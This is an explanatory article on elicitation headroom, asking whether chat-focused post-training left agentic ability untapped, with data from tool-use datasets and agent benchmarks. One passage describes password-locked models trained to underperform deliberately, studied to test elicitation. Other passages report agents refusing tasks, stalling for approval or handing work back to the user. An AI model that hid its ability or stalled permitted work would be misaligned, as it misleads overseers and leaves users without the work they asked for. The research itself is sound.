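# Chat-focused post-training and the untapped agentic ability of language models

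## What is elicitation headroom, and why might chat training leave some behind?

Elicitation headroom is the difference between a language model's default score on a task and the best score it reaches after a stated amount of elicitation effort. Elicitation means bringing out a model's ability through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or a little extra training. A low score can come from a weak model or from a capable model in an unsuitable set-up, and measuring the headroom helps to tell the two apart.

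From 2022, developers tuned their models mainly to answer people in a chat. Later they gave the models work that takes many steps, such as repairing software or searching the web. One hypothesis is that this order left models close to their best at answering questions but well below their best as agents, so modest effort could greatly raise their agentic scores. Since 2024, developers have also trained models directly on agentic work, which may have removed some or all of that headroom.

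### From predicting text to answering people

A language model's training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

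Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model responds. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same prediction objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than imitate questions. Special markers separate the user's turn from the model's.

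Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the next step in the classic recipe. People compare several answers to one prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, a tuned version of GPT-3, to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

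A program can check the results of some tasks without human judgement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to give a reward of 1 if the final number in a mathematics answer is right or if code passes its tests, and normally 0 otherwise. The model produces several answers to each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that earned the reward.

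A chat checkpoint is a released model whose post-training consisted mainly of conversations and single answers. It may have gone through all of these stages with very little practice at taking actions.

### Working in a loop

In an agentic task, the model has to act, read the result and act again. To fix a program that fails its tests, for example, the model may request a test run, read the error message, open the relevant file, change a line and run the tests again. The model only writes text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, recognises a tool request in that text, runs the tool, appends the output and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Lambert gives a working version of this loop in about ten lines of code. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's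 responses.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast with chat training mathematically. In preference training, an episode has one step (horizon T = 1). The state is the prompt, the action *a* is the whole response, and training maximises the expected reward E[r(a)]. Training on single mathematics answers checked by rule has the same structure. In agentic reinforcement learning, the horizon is greater than one. At each step *t*, the model receives an observation of the state s_t, most of which may be hidden, and takes an action a_t. The state then changes depending on that action. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the trajectory, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

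A one-step episode therefore gives no direct reward for looking up a missing fact before acting, or for recovering from a mistake made five steps earlier. Models may still learn these skills from other data, and the contrast with multi-step training is less sharp in practice, since conversations can run over many turns and supervised examples can include tool calls. Still, the lack of direct reward is a reason to suspect a format mismatch, where the tasks in a model's post-training differ in form from the task in the test. An agentic checkpoint, a released model whose post-training included many multi-step tasks with tools, should be less affected.

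### Measuring headroom

The definition has three arguments:

H(model, task, effort) = best score the model reaches on the task with at most that effort − its default score

The default score is what the released model gets with a plain prompt, a plain scaffold and one attempt per problem. The figure is meaningless unless it is reported with the effort involved. For example, suppose models A and B attempt the same hundred software repairs.

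| Effort allowed | A: best score | A: headroom | B: best score | B: headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 20% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| An afternoon of prompt changes | 24% | 4 points | 40% | 10 points |
| The above, plus two weeks on the scaffold | 35% | 15 points | 42% | 12 points |
| The above, plus fine-tuning on 5,000 trajectories | 55% | 35 points | 45% | 15 points |

An afternoon's work suggests that B has more untapped ability, but fine-tuning reveals far more in A. Each finding is correct for the effort involved, so reporting only that A has "35 points of headroom" would mislead anyone who could only change the prompt. With unlimited effort, headroom stops being a meaningful concept, because that effort could include training a much better model.

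A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on elicitation effort. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a 2026 comparison of agent scaffolds, cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

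Repeated sampling is a form of effort with a measure of its own. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@10 of about 65% on it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate the quantity by drawing n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones. For each problem,

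pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Their results also show why a high pass@k need not mean usable ability. Codex-S, a GPT model they fine-tuned on code, solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, but achieving that gain of about 40 points in practice requires having the tests to pick out a correct sample. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, the score was 44.5%, only about 7 points higher than with one sample.

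### Where the concern came from

The idea that tuning draws out existing ability dates back to InstructGPT. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The company reasoned that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of post-training enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. They compared these by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the enhancement. In one of their examples, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search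 engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about twenty times as much training compute, while the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the smaller model's pretraining.

Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and ran no experiments of their own, and because a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another. They estimated that InstructGPT's tuning was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute for following instructions, but brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. So headroom depends on the task as much as on the effort, and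 the hypothesis about chat and agents relies on this variation across tasks.

In March 2024, the evaluation organisation METR (2024) published capability elicitation guidelines, written mainly for autonomous agents. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. The evaluator gives the model basic fine-tuning for agency and a good scaffold, then reads and sorts the remaining failures. Some are spurious, meaning that a small amount of training data, a scaffold change or a bug fix would remove them on nearly any task. The evaluator fixes these even during the final test. Others are real limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept or trouble using information from earlier in a long context. The evaluator tries to reduce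 these on a separate set of practice tasks, and any that remain in the final test count against the model. Other failures involve tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task worsens performance on another.

Several of the spurious failures look like chat habits carried into the wrong setting. The model describes a solution without carrying it out, leaves part of the job to a human who is not there, or stops to wait for approval. Among the causes, METR listed insufficient fine-tuning for agency and a gap between the disposition that suits the main product and the one that suits the evaluation. METR based its guidelines on experience rather than measurement and describes them as "informed and reasoned guesses". In a companion experiment on GPT-4, METR (2024) suggested that abilities further from the tasks OpenAI had already optimised for might have more headroom left, which is close to the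 present hypothesis. Government testers also took up the practice. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of negative results.

### Three claims and two rivals

The hypothesis combines three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

According to the saturation claim, language models already answer questions nearly as well as they can because post-training targeted that skill. A model's own ceiling may be well below 100%. If it scores 40% on a very hard exam and no reasonable effort raises that score, it is fully elicited. The claim is wrong if better prompts or light fine-tuning still raise question-answering scores substantially. It is also wrong if scores are near their ceiling for another reason, such as pretraining text already containing so many questions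 with answers.

The coverage claim is that post-training data rarely contained agentic formats. Whether this is true is a historical question, and the answer may differ between a model from 2023 and one from 2026.

The recovery claim is that modest effort can remove the resulting shortfall, which would make it headroom rather than missing ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to perform badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore it in full. This is a reason to treat easy recovery as a sign of existing ability, but it isn't proof, because a model may also learn an easy new skill from a handful of examples. A failed attempt at elicitation doesn't prove that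 the ability is missing either, since the demonstrations may have been poor. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that teaches an ability from fine-tuning that elicits one.

OpenAI's argument that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities because it uses little compute is also weaker now. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, and developers have greatly increased their post-training compute since. Lambert, who once described post-training in general as elicitation, now expects that view to hold only for light post-training. A rise in an agentic score after months of large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that the model already had the ability.

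One rival explanation is that the chat checkpoint lacks the ability. Answering a question about a library and repairing a bug in it may draw on different skills, and a model can have only the first. METR's list of real limitations describes how a missing ability would appear in a transcript. If this explanation is right, prompts and scaffolds should help little, and closing the gap should require a stronger base model or extensive training.

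The other rival explanation is that long tasks are harder because errors accumulate, even without missing skills or a format mismatch. A model that gets 99% of its steps right and cannot recover from a mistake completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Low agentic scores alongside high question-answering scores would then be normal even for a fully elicited model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses task length as its measure, rating a model by how long humans typically take on the tasks that it completes half the time.

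These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. *AgentSynth* (2025), a benchmark of computer-use tasks at six levels of difficulty, compared models on their own with the same models in a scaffold that adds planning and self-checking. The scaffold roughly doubled the weaker models' success rate at the easiest level, which looks like headroom. But every model in the comparison succeeded less often as the tasks got harder, which we would expect under either rival explanation.

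## How much multi-step tool use did early instruction data contain?

The general instruction data that developers published in 2021 and 2022 contained almost no multi-step tool use. Large public collections of trajectories appeared in the second half of 2023, and even in 2025 most public examples labelled as agent data lasted only one or two rounds. The claim that early instruction data barely covered multi-step tool use therefore holds well for openly documented models, but how much of it closed models were trained on is mostly unknown.

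Even datasets about tools often contain no trajectories, because many of them hold only the text of a single call.

### Instruction corpora and the first tool datasets

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, an early instruction-tuning effort at Google. The researchers grouped 62 existing text datasets into twelve kinds of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. In a typical example, the model gets a question about whether one sentence follows from another and replies once. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the most popular public collections of this kind and added new templates. The evaluations resembled the data. They covered question answering, inference between sentences, step-by-step reasoning, and two exam-like benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and none of them requires a tool.

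With InstructGPT, OpenAI turned from academic datasets to requests that users sent to its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the aim as following "a broad class of written instructions". *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) gave outside researchers a large public dataset for the same style of training. Another common source was ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. For *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues extracted 60,766 English conversations from it. Such conversations can run over many turns, but the model's next input comes from a person, not a tool.

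Some narrower projects did include demonstrations of tool use. OpenAI collected human demonstrations of web browsing in 2021 for WebGPT, which *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) cites. But WebGPT was a specialised model, and the public instruction collections of the time did not follow its example.

In 2023 several groups published tool-use datasets. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared four of them with its own, ToolBench. APIBench pairs each request with a single call that was never run. ToolAlpaca uses simulated tools. API-Bank and an earlier dataset also called ToolBench include real calls, but only 568 and 3,926 of them, against 469,585 in the new ToolBench. The table also includes Zeng and colleagues' AgentInstruct.

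| Dataset | Examples | Average steps or turns | What the model reads after its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 source datasets | 1 | Nothing |
| ShareGPT (English subset) | 60,766 | Varies | The user's next message |
| APIBench | 17,002 | 1.0 | Nothing |
| ToolAlpaca | 3,938 | 1.0 | A simulated reply |
| API-Bank | 274 | 2.1 | A real tool's reply |
| Earlier ToolBench | 2,746 | 5.9 | A real tool's reply |
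| ToolBench (Qin and colleagues) | 126,486 | 4.0 | A real tool's reply |
| AgentInstruct | 1,866 | 5.2 | The environment's reply |

Other sources count some of these differently, but the differences are too small to change the overall conclusion. For example, *API-BLEND* (2024) lists 314 test dialogues and about 1,800 training dialogues for API-Bank.

The number of examples is also a poor guide to the number of trajectories. According to *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), the API-BLEND collection holds 189,040 tasks, more than ToolBench, but its tools are simulated and can't be called. The tools in Seal-Tools and ToolACE, two other datasets from 2024, are also simulated and can't be called. This fits the account in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) that early research mainly tested whether a model could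 choose and execute one correct call, and that long chains of calls became the central problem later.

### Why trajectories were scarce

Zeng and colleagues contrast agent data with the instruction data used for FLAN and InstructGPT. They write that researchers had already collected language instructions widely, but that an agent task also needs a trajectory, a record of the agent finding its way through a complex environment. The FLAN team only had to write ten templates to turn a text dataset into instructions, while producing a trajectory requires a working environment, a way to check the result, and a person or model that can complete the task.

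Qin and colleagues gathered 10,853 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for programming interfaces (APIs). Many returned errors or were otherwise unreliable, and only 3,451 remained after filtering.

Where no training set existed, Zeng and colleagues had to devise a way to check results. For operating-system tasks, they asked GPT-4 to write a task, a reference solution and a script for comparing answers. A second instance of GPT-4 then attempted the task. The researchers ran the reference solution, used the script to compare the two results, and kept the trajectory only if they matched.

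The model demonstrating the tasks was often the weakest part of the process. Zeng and colleagues got only 1,866 usable trajectories (5.3%) from 35,341 instructions across six kinds of task. Much of this loss came from Mind2Web, a dataset of website navigation that supplied two-thirds of the instructions. Only 0.5% of its instructions yielded a usable trajectory, and a limited budget forced the team to use the weaker GPT-3.5 for part of the work. Without Mind2Web the yield was about 15%, which is still low. Relaxing the standard would not have helped, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered trajectories scored 0.47 on unfamiliar agent tasks, against 0.65 for one trained on the filtered set.

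Qin and colleagues collected more solutions for ToolBench by letting ChatGPT, which generated the demonstrations, abandon a failing series of calls, return to an earlier point and try something different. This search procedure solved 63.8% of instructions in a test sample, compared with 35.3% for a single attempt without backtracking and 44.5% for repeated attempts of that kind at the same cost. It produced the dataset's 126,486 solutions from nearly 200,000 instructions.

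Developers have since found other sources of trajectories. In *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list human experts, strong models, a model's own exploration, and groups of models working together. They say self-exploration spread because proprietary models such as GPT-4 are expensive.

### What the first agent datasets gained and cost

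AgentInstruct covers household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping, website navigation, knowledge-graph queries, operating-system tasks and databases. The household tasks average 13.5 turns and the database tasks about two. Zeng and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model family, at three sizes. AgentInstruct trajectories made up one-fifth of the training mixture, and ShareGPT conversations made up the rest.

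They then tested the models on six tasks that were not in the training data, ranging from simulated science experiments to a card game. The overall score is a weighted average, scaled so that a typical model in the comparison scores 1. Tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.51 to 1.40, nearly level with GPT-3.5 at 1.49. GPT-4 scored 2.13. On MiniWoB++, a set of everyday computer tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 0.7% to 60.7%.

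General ability barely changed. On a combined score for knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation, the smallest model lost 1%, the middle one lost 7% and the largest gained 1%. The largest model lost 2.6 points on MMLU but gained 5 on school mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the chat models already had agent abilities and that tuning activated them. Their main evidence is that tuning eliminated mistakes the models had often made before, such as repeating themselves, issuing invalid actions or refusing to answer. In one case, Llama 2 chat got an error from a function call and told the user to implement the function. This resembles the chat habits that METR lists as causes of spurious failures in agents.

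Their own ablation complicates the conclusion. They also trained models on the conversations alone and on the trajectories alone, with these held-out scores:

| Model size | Llama 2 chat | After conversations only | After trajectories only | After the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70 billion | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

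At the two smaller sizes, ordinary conversations account for nearly all of the gain on unfamiliar agent tasks. Training on trajectories alone made those models far worse and cut their general score by about two-thirds. Only the largest model gained substantially from adding trajectories, and conversations alone still produced about half of its improvement. So Llama 2 chat had room to improve on agentic tasks, but a lack of trajectories can explain only part of the shortfall. Better conversations, many of them from a stronger model, made up much of the rest.

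In the ToolBench study, Qin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models that other groups had tuned for dialogue and general instructions. Neither completed a single instruction, despite extensive prompt engineering. ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Qin and colleagues tuned on ToolBench, completed 29.0% without the search procedure and 66.7% with it. ChatGPT, which had supplied the demonstrations, completed 40.2% and 64.8%, respectively. ToolLLaMA also did well with tools from categories absent from its training data.

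A lack of tool-use training data may not be the only reason Vicuna and Alpaca scored zero. Tool replies can be very long, and Qin and colleagues had to double Llama 2's context length, the amount of text it can read at once, before training ToolLLaMA. Vicuna and Alpaca did not get this extension. The held-out tools also came from the same marketplace as the training tools. ChatGPT graded the results and agreed with human graders on 87.1% of pass judgements.

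In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined ToolBench and AgentInstruct into a set of 24,703 examples, 22,867 of them from ToolBench. They suspected that rigid templates taught the model the format at the expense of the reasoning, so they rewrote most of the trajectories as ordinary dialogue. They also mixed in an equal proportion of ShareGPT conversations.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned with agent data improved its average score on five held-out tests from 27.2 to 41.7, compared with 47.8 for GPT-3.5. Most of the gain came from T-Eval, a test of tool use, where its score rose from 27.4 to 66.0. On WebArena, which asks a model to complete tasks on realistic websites, its success rate rose only from 1.2% to 4.7%. Compared with tuning on general data alone, adding agent data changed knowledge, mathematics and coding scores by between −0.3 and +1.1 points across three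 model sizes.

Narrow agent tuning was more clearly harmful. FireAct, an earlier model tuned on agent trajectories, averaged 16.6 on the same five tests, well below untuned Llama 2. It often produced tool calls when a plain answer was right. Training data that contains only successful tool use does little to teach a model when a tool is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues reduced unneeded tool calls in their own model by adding examples in which the user asks for a tool that is not available, or has tools but only wants to talk.

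Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of agent data. The first quarter, about 6,000 examples, brought the largest gain on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several searches, and each further quarter added less. They took this as a sign that a small amount of agent data elicits most of the ability. The evidence is suggestive at best, since returns often diminish in the same way when a model learns something new.

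### Pooling public data

By 2025 researchers had published many more trajectories, and Song and colleagues argue that incompatible formats had become the main obstacle, rather than scarcity. Their Agent Data Protocol represents any trajectory as alternating actions and observations. An action can be a tool call, code or a message, and an observation can be text or a web page. With one converter per dataset and one per scaffold, a developer can train on all the datasets together.

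They converted 13 datasets, which together hold about 1.3 million examples. The headline number greatly overstates the amount of long agentic work, as a breakdown by type makes clear:

| Type of data | Examples | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Orca AgentInstruct (Microsoft's synthetic tool-use instructions) | 1,046,100 | 1.3 |
| Synatra (web demonstrations written from tutorials) | 99,900 | 1.0 |
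| Coding with feedback from running the code | 73,500 | 4.0 |
| Other web browsing, four datasets | 19,700 | 3.9 to 10.1 |
| Repairing software repositories, three datasets | 18,900 | 16.2 to 26.8 |
| Mixed tasks, including the original AgentInstruct | 2,100 | 8.2 to 18.3 |

Song and colleagues give an overall average of 10.1 rounds, but this weights every dataset equally. Weighted by number of examples, the average is about 1.8. Only about 31,000 examples, or 2.5% of the pool, belong to datasets that average eight rounds or more.

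Song and colleagues also trained on only part of the pool. They kept one in a thousand of the Orca examples and one in a hundred from Synatra, and repeated some of the smaller datasets. The mixtures had about 30,000 examples for coding and general tool use, and about 20,000 for the web. They used these to tune Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open family of coding models from 2024.

The gains were large on SWE-bench Verified and WebArena. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.4% to 20.2% in one scaffold and from 2.8% to 20.4% in another. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2% to 40.3% and from 10.6% to 36.8%. On WebArena, the smaller model rose from 4.5% to 21.0%. On GAIA, a set of research questions that need several tools, Song and colleagues report a much smaller gain, from 7.3% to 9.1%.

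If chat-focused post-training leaves agentic ability untapped, we would expect near-zero scores to rise this far after 30,000 examples. Before tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model solved almost five times as many problems in one scaffold as in the other. After tuning, the two scores were close, so some of the original deficit came from unfamiliar tools and formats. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gain was new skill, because the training trajectories also demonstrate how to repair software.

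Training on a mixture of datasets usually worked better than training on one. With about 30,000 examples in each case, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 16.6% on SWE-bench Verified after training on the mixture and 11.0% after training on SWE-smith, a single software dataset. On GAIA, a model trained only on AgentInstruct scored 0.6%, well below an untuned model's 7.3%. At 32 billion parameters, however, training on SWE-smith alone gave a score of 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, practically the same as the mixture.

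In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted ten public tool-calling datasets into 1.5 million conversations and kept 387,123 after filtering. Most of these, 319,669, came from Toucan, which synthesises tasks around real servers that offer tools to models. Liang and colleagues added 2,937 synthetic examples of their own. The more than 22,000 tools span 13 domains, including finance, travel, health and education.

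The synthetic examples were meant to fill a gap in the public data. Tool calls are parallel when they do not depend on one another, as in looking up the weather in three cities, and serial when the result of one determines the next, as in finding a flight and then booking it by its number. In a sample from the public pool, Liang and colleagues counted 5.7 parallel examples for every serial one. Serial calls are closer to agentic work, so even a dataset with many calls per task may contain few examples of responding to results.

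Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose every tool correctly on 22.7% of multi-call tasks. Training on the full collection raised this to 80.7%. Training on a sample of only 979 public examples raised it to 59.7%, and training on 979 examples with one call each raised it to 51.9%. Since the model got better at choosing several tools from examples that used only one, it probably learned the conventions of the test more than any skill at long tasks.

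The model improved much less on longer exchanges. In conversations with several user turns, it still never chose every tool correctly, although the average share of correct choices within a conversation rose from 25.8% to 39.4%. The baseline may be artificially low because Liang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning. Their tests compare the model's calls with a fixed answer key and run no live tools, so they cannot measure whether the model would recover from an error.

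### What the public record leaves open

Public datasets are weak evidence of how the leading models were trained. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how the best closed models had learned to use tools. By then OpenAI had tuned some models for tool use, releasing versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2023 that could request a function by name and supply its arguments in a structured form. Qin and colleagues used this feature to build ToolBench with ChatGPT. So by mid-2023 it was already wrong to assume that OpenAI's models were post-trained only for chat, though training on single function calls need not include long trajectories.

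Models that lacked tool data could still score above zero. In the ToolBench tests, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022 before it offered function calling, completed 16.5% of instructions with straight attempts and 43.1% with the search procedure. Claude 2, a newer model from Anthropic, completed 6.8% and 22.6%. Without knowing what either company trained on, nobody can attribute that difference to coverage of tool use. Pretraining may also have included command-line logs, code and technical instructions, which an inventory of post-training data would miss.

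The AgentTuning ablation is the most direct evidence on whether the scarcity of multi-step tool use data lowered scores, and its results are mixed. Adding trajectories to the conversations made almost no difference on unfamiliar tasks for the two smaller Llama 2 models, but raised the largest model's score by more than 40%. Llama 2 chat's refusals and its tendency to hand work back to the user suggest that chat training itself may also have lowered scores by teaching behaviour that hinders agents.

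## How could training on chat lower a model's agentic scores?

Chat training could lower a model's agentic scores in two ways. It gives the model little practice at acting on results, and it may teach habits that suit a conversation but disrupt a task. Even a small drop in reliability at each step makes a long task much more likely to fail. Agents make the mistakes we would expect from such training, but most of those mistakes would also appear in a model that lacked agentic skill.

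### One task in two settings

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments. In one database task, the model has to change the capacity of a team called the Princeton Tigers to 45,000.

In a chat, someone who asks how to do this wants an explanation. A good reply names the right database command, UPDATE, and shows how to fill it in. The person can correct a column name if the reply gets it wrong, and can ask again if the command fails.

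In the agent version, a program reads the model's reply and runs the command in it. The model had to write the label "Action: Operation" followed by a working command. GPT-4 instead left out the label and wrote a short lesson on UPDATE, with placeholders where the names and values belonged, then proposed to execute the operation. Liu and colleagues speculate that the model neglected the instructions because it had absorbed certain output patterns during training or alignment.

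A careful attempt at this task takes several steps, and a chat habit could do harm at each of them:

| What the agent should do | Habit from chat | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the table's columns | Guess the column name | The command fails or changes the wrong field |
| Send the command in the required format | Explain the command in prose | The scaffold finds nothing to run |
| Read the error message and correct the command | Apologise and move on | The capacity stays the same |
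| Query the row to check the new value | End the turn after one complete-looking reply | The mistake goes unnoticed |
| Report that the task is done | Ask the user to confirm or to run the last command | The run stalls, because no user is there |

Chat training can reward these habits because raters judge whether a single reply looks complete and helpful, often without running anything. A clarifying question can earn a good rating because a person is there to answer it.

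Similar behaviour appears in real agent runs. *WideSearch* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well agents collect large sets of facts from the web, reports that some models asked for a narrower question instead of answering, and some declined because the answer would not fit into a single output. The documentation for UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a general-purpose scaffold, describes models that announce a tool call but do not make it.

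### Interface failures and execution failures

An interface failure occurs when the scaffold cannot read or run the model's action. The action may lack a bracket, name a nonexistent tool, or be written in prose. In an execution failure, the actions run but the agent handles the task badly, for example by repeating itself, skipping a check or stopping too soon. *Sentry* (2026), a method for helping agents recover from failures, likewise separates actions that the environment cannot execute from looping and stopping at the wrong time.

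An interface failure is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the task, and changing the scaffold can often remove it. For instance, when a model stops calling tools, the scaffold documented by UK AISI automatically sends a message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Execution failures may be harder to remove because a scaffold can't easily supply a check that the agent omitted.

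A benchmark's interface can lower a model's score. *UniACE* (2026), a common framework for running agent benchmarks, reran the AgentBench database tasks with structured tool calls in place of the original text format. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The execution traces suggested that most of GPT-3.5's gain came from fewer unreadable actions.

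The rerun changed more than the format, however. The original database test did not let a model retry after a badly formatted reply, while the rerun allowed up to 20 steps, and Llama 2 used about eight on average. Whether a format makes a test easier or harder can also depend on the task and the model. With the new interface, Llama 2's score fell from 21.3% to 0.6% on a card game and from 19.0% to zero on web browsing.

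### How small losses add up

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 89% right would seem fairly close on single questions, but on a 30-step task the first would succeed about 74% of the time and the second about 3%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

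H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the formula gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and only 6 steps at 89%. A format mismatch that lowered per-step accuracy by ten points could therefore barely affect question answering and still cause long tasks to fail. But the formula does not depend on why a step fails, so a missing skill that lowered accuracy by the same amount would have the same effect.

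The formula is also only a rough guide, because errors are not independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 78% of steps right on the others. It still averages 89% per step, but it completes about half of the 30-step tasks rather than the 3% given by the formula.

Repairing mistakes matters even more. If an agent gets 89% of steps right on the first try, then notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 98.9% per step, and it completes 30 steps about 72% of the time. A chat checkpoint that rarely made such repairs could fall far behind on long tasks even if its first attempts were good.

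Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

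To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. This may be because a model trained to predict text continues an error-filled record with more errors. That tendency would come from pretraining rather than from chat training.

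Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The record also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have helped them handle each turn independently.

A sudden drop in scores on long tasks may come from a setting in the test rather than from the model. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), agents succeeded on 91.2% of tasks with 2 tool calls, 87.5% with 6 and 85.0% with 14. If the success rate per call stayed constant, the 14-call result would predict about 71% at 30 calls, but agents completed none of the 30-call tasks. Most of those attempts had reached their limit of 128,000 tokens.

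### Failure counts from 2023

Liu and colleagues recorded how every AgentBench run ended. Two of the categories are interface failures: invalid format, where the program could not parse the model's reply, and invalid action, where the reply was parsed but the environment did not allow the action. The step-limit category also includes runs in which the model repeated itself for many turns.

| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Step limit |
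|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household tasks | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

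The remaining runs exceeded the model's context length. These figures are not failure rates, because a run could end normally with a wrong answer, and a puzzle run could earn partial credit even if it reached the limit.

Error rates depend heavily on the environment. Invalid formats were common in the database tasks, where the parser was strict, and in the card game, which had long instructions. In the household tasks, models often chose actions that were not on the permitted list.

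Across all environments, unreadable or impermissible actions ended 10.6% of runs by commercial models and 24.0% of runs by open models. The step limit was a more common visible problem, ending 24.9% and 36.9% of runs, respectively, even in 2023, when most of these models had been tuned mainly for conversation.

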